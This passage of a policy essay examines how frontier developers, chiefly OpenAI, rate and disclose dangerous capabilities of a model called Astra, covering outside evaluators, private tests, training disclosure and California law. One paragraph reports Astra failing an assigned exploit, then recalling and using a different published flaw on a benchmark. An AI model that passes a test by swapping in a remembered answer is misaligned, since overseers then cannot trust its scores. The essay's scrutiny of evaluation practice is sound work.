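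Automated AI research is also both a dangerous capability and a product. In its system card of 3 September, OpenAI rated Astra below High for self-improvement, although the model scored 78 per cent on finding and fixing real bugs that had taken the company's researchers hours or days. Three days later, OpenAI announced its automated research intern. This was a more impressive claim than the rating, but it placed no obligations on the company.

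Competition gives developers another reason to understate danger. The framework allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. A rival is more likely to release such a model when the dangerous skill is one that all of them sell.

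### Protecting the signal

Outside evaluators can reduce both temptations if they get access before release and control what they publish. Developers have partly adopted this. Irregular and SecureBio tested Astra before its launch, SecureBio had GPT-6.2 Astra for about three weeks before its release, and METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. But under its 2025 framework, OpenAI commits to outside capability tests only when it thinks a release warrants them and they are "available and feasible". OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. In August the company said only that it intended to involve outside organizations as its new approach develops. A stronger commitment would guarantee a minimum testing period and let evaluators publish their conclusions without the developer's approval.

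Private tests help separate real skill from familiarity. OpenAI suspected that Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench partly reflected flaws it remembered. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Developers have adopted this kind of test fairly widely, and Irregular keeps some of its own. A developer that owns the test can still decide when to run it and which results to report, so tests held by outsiders offer more protection.

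Developers could also disclose whether they trained for the skill that a risk test measures. They do this voluntarily and unevenly. Anthropic disclosed it for Mythos Preview, and OpenAI did for GPT-5.3-Codex, but the training section of Astra's system card mentions only diverse data and reinforcement learning, not whether OpenAI trained the model to write exploits. Without that information, readers can't tell how much of the gain over Sol came from general improvement.

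Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI revised the card to explain which of its alignment tests (tests of whether the model behaves as intended) it had built after training, and how the test based on Hugging Face related to that training. It could disclose the same information for each hacking and biology test, along with the refusal rate and the computing budget. This would reveal few trade secrets and let readers start to separate domain gain (D) from test-specific gain (T).

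So far, the law makes only some of these promises binding. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to meet the requirements of California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and this framework overlaps with the Preparedness Framework only in some areas. California can fine a developer for breaking the framework it publishes under the law, so whether the state could enforce an instruction such as "halt further development" may depend on which document contains it. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small compared with the $1 billion that OpenAI committed to Daybreak on the day it launched Astra.
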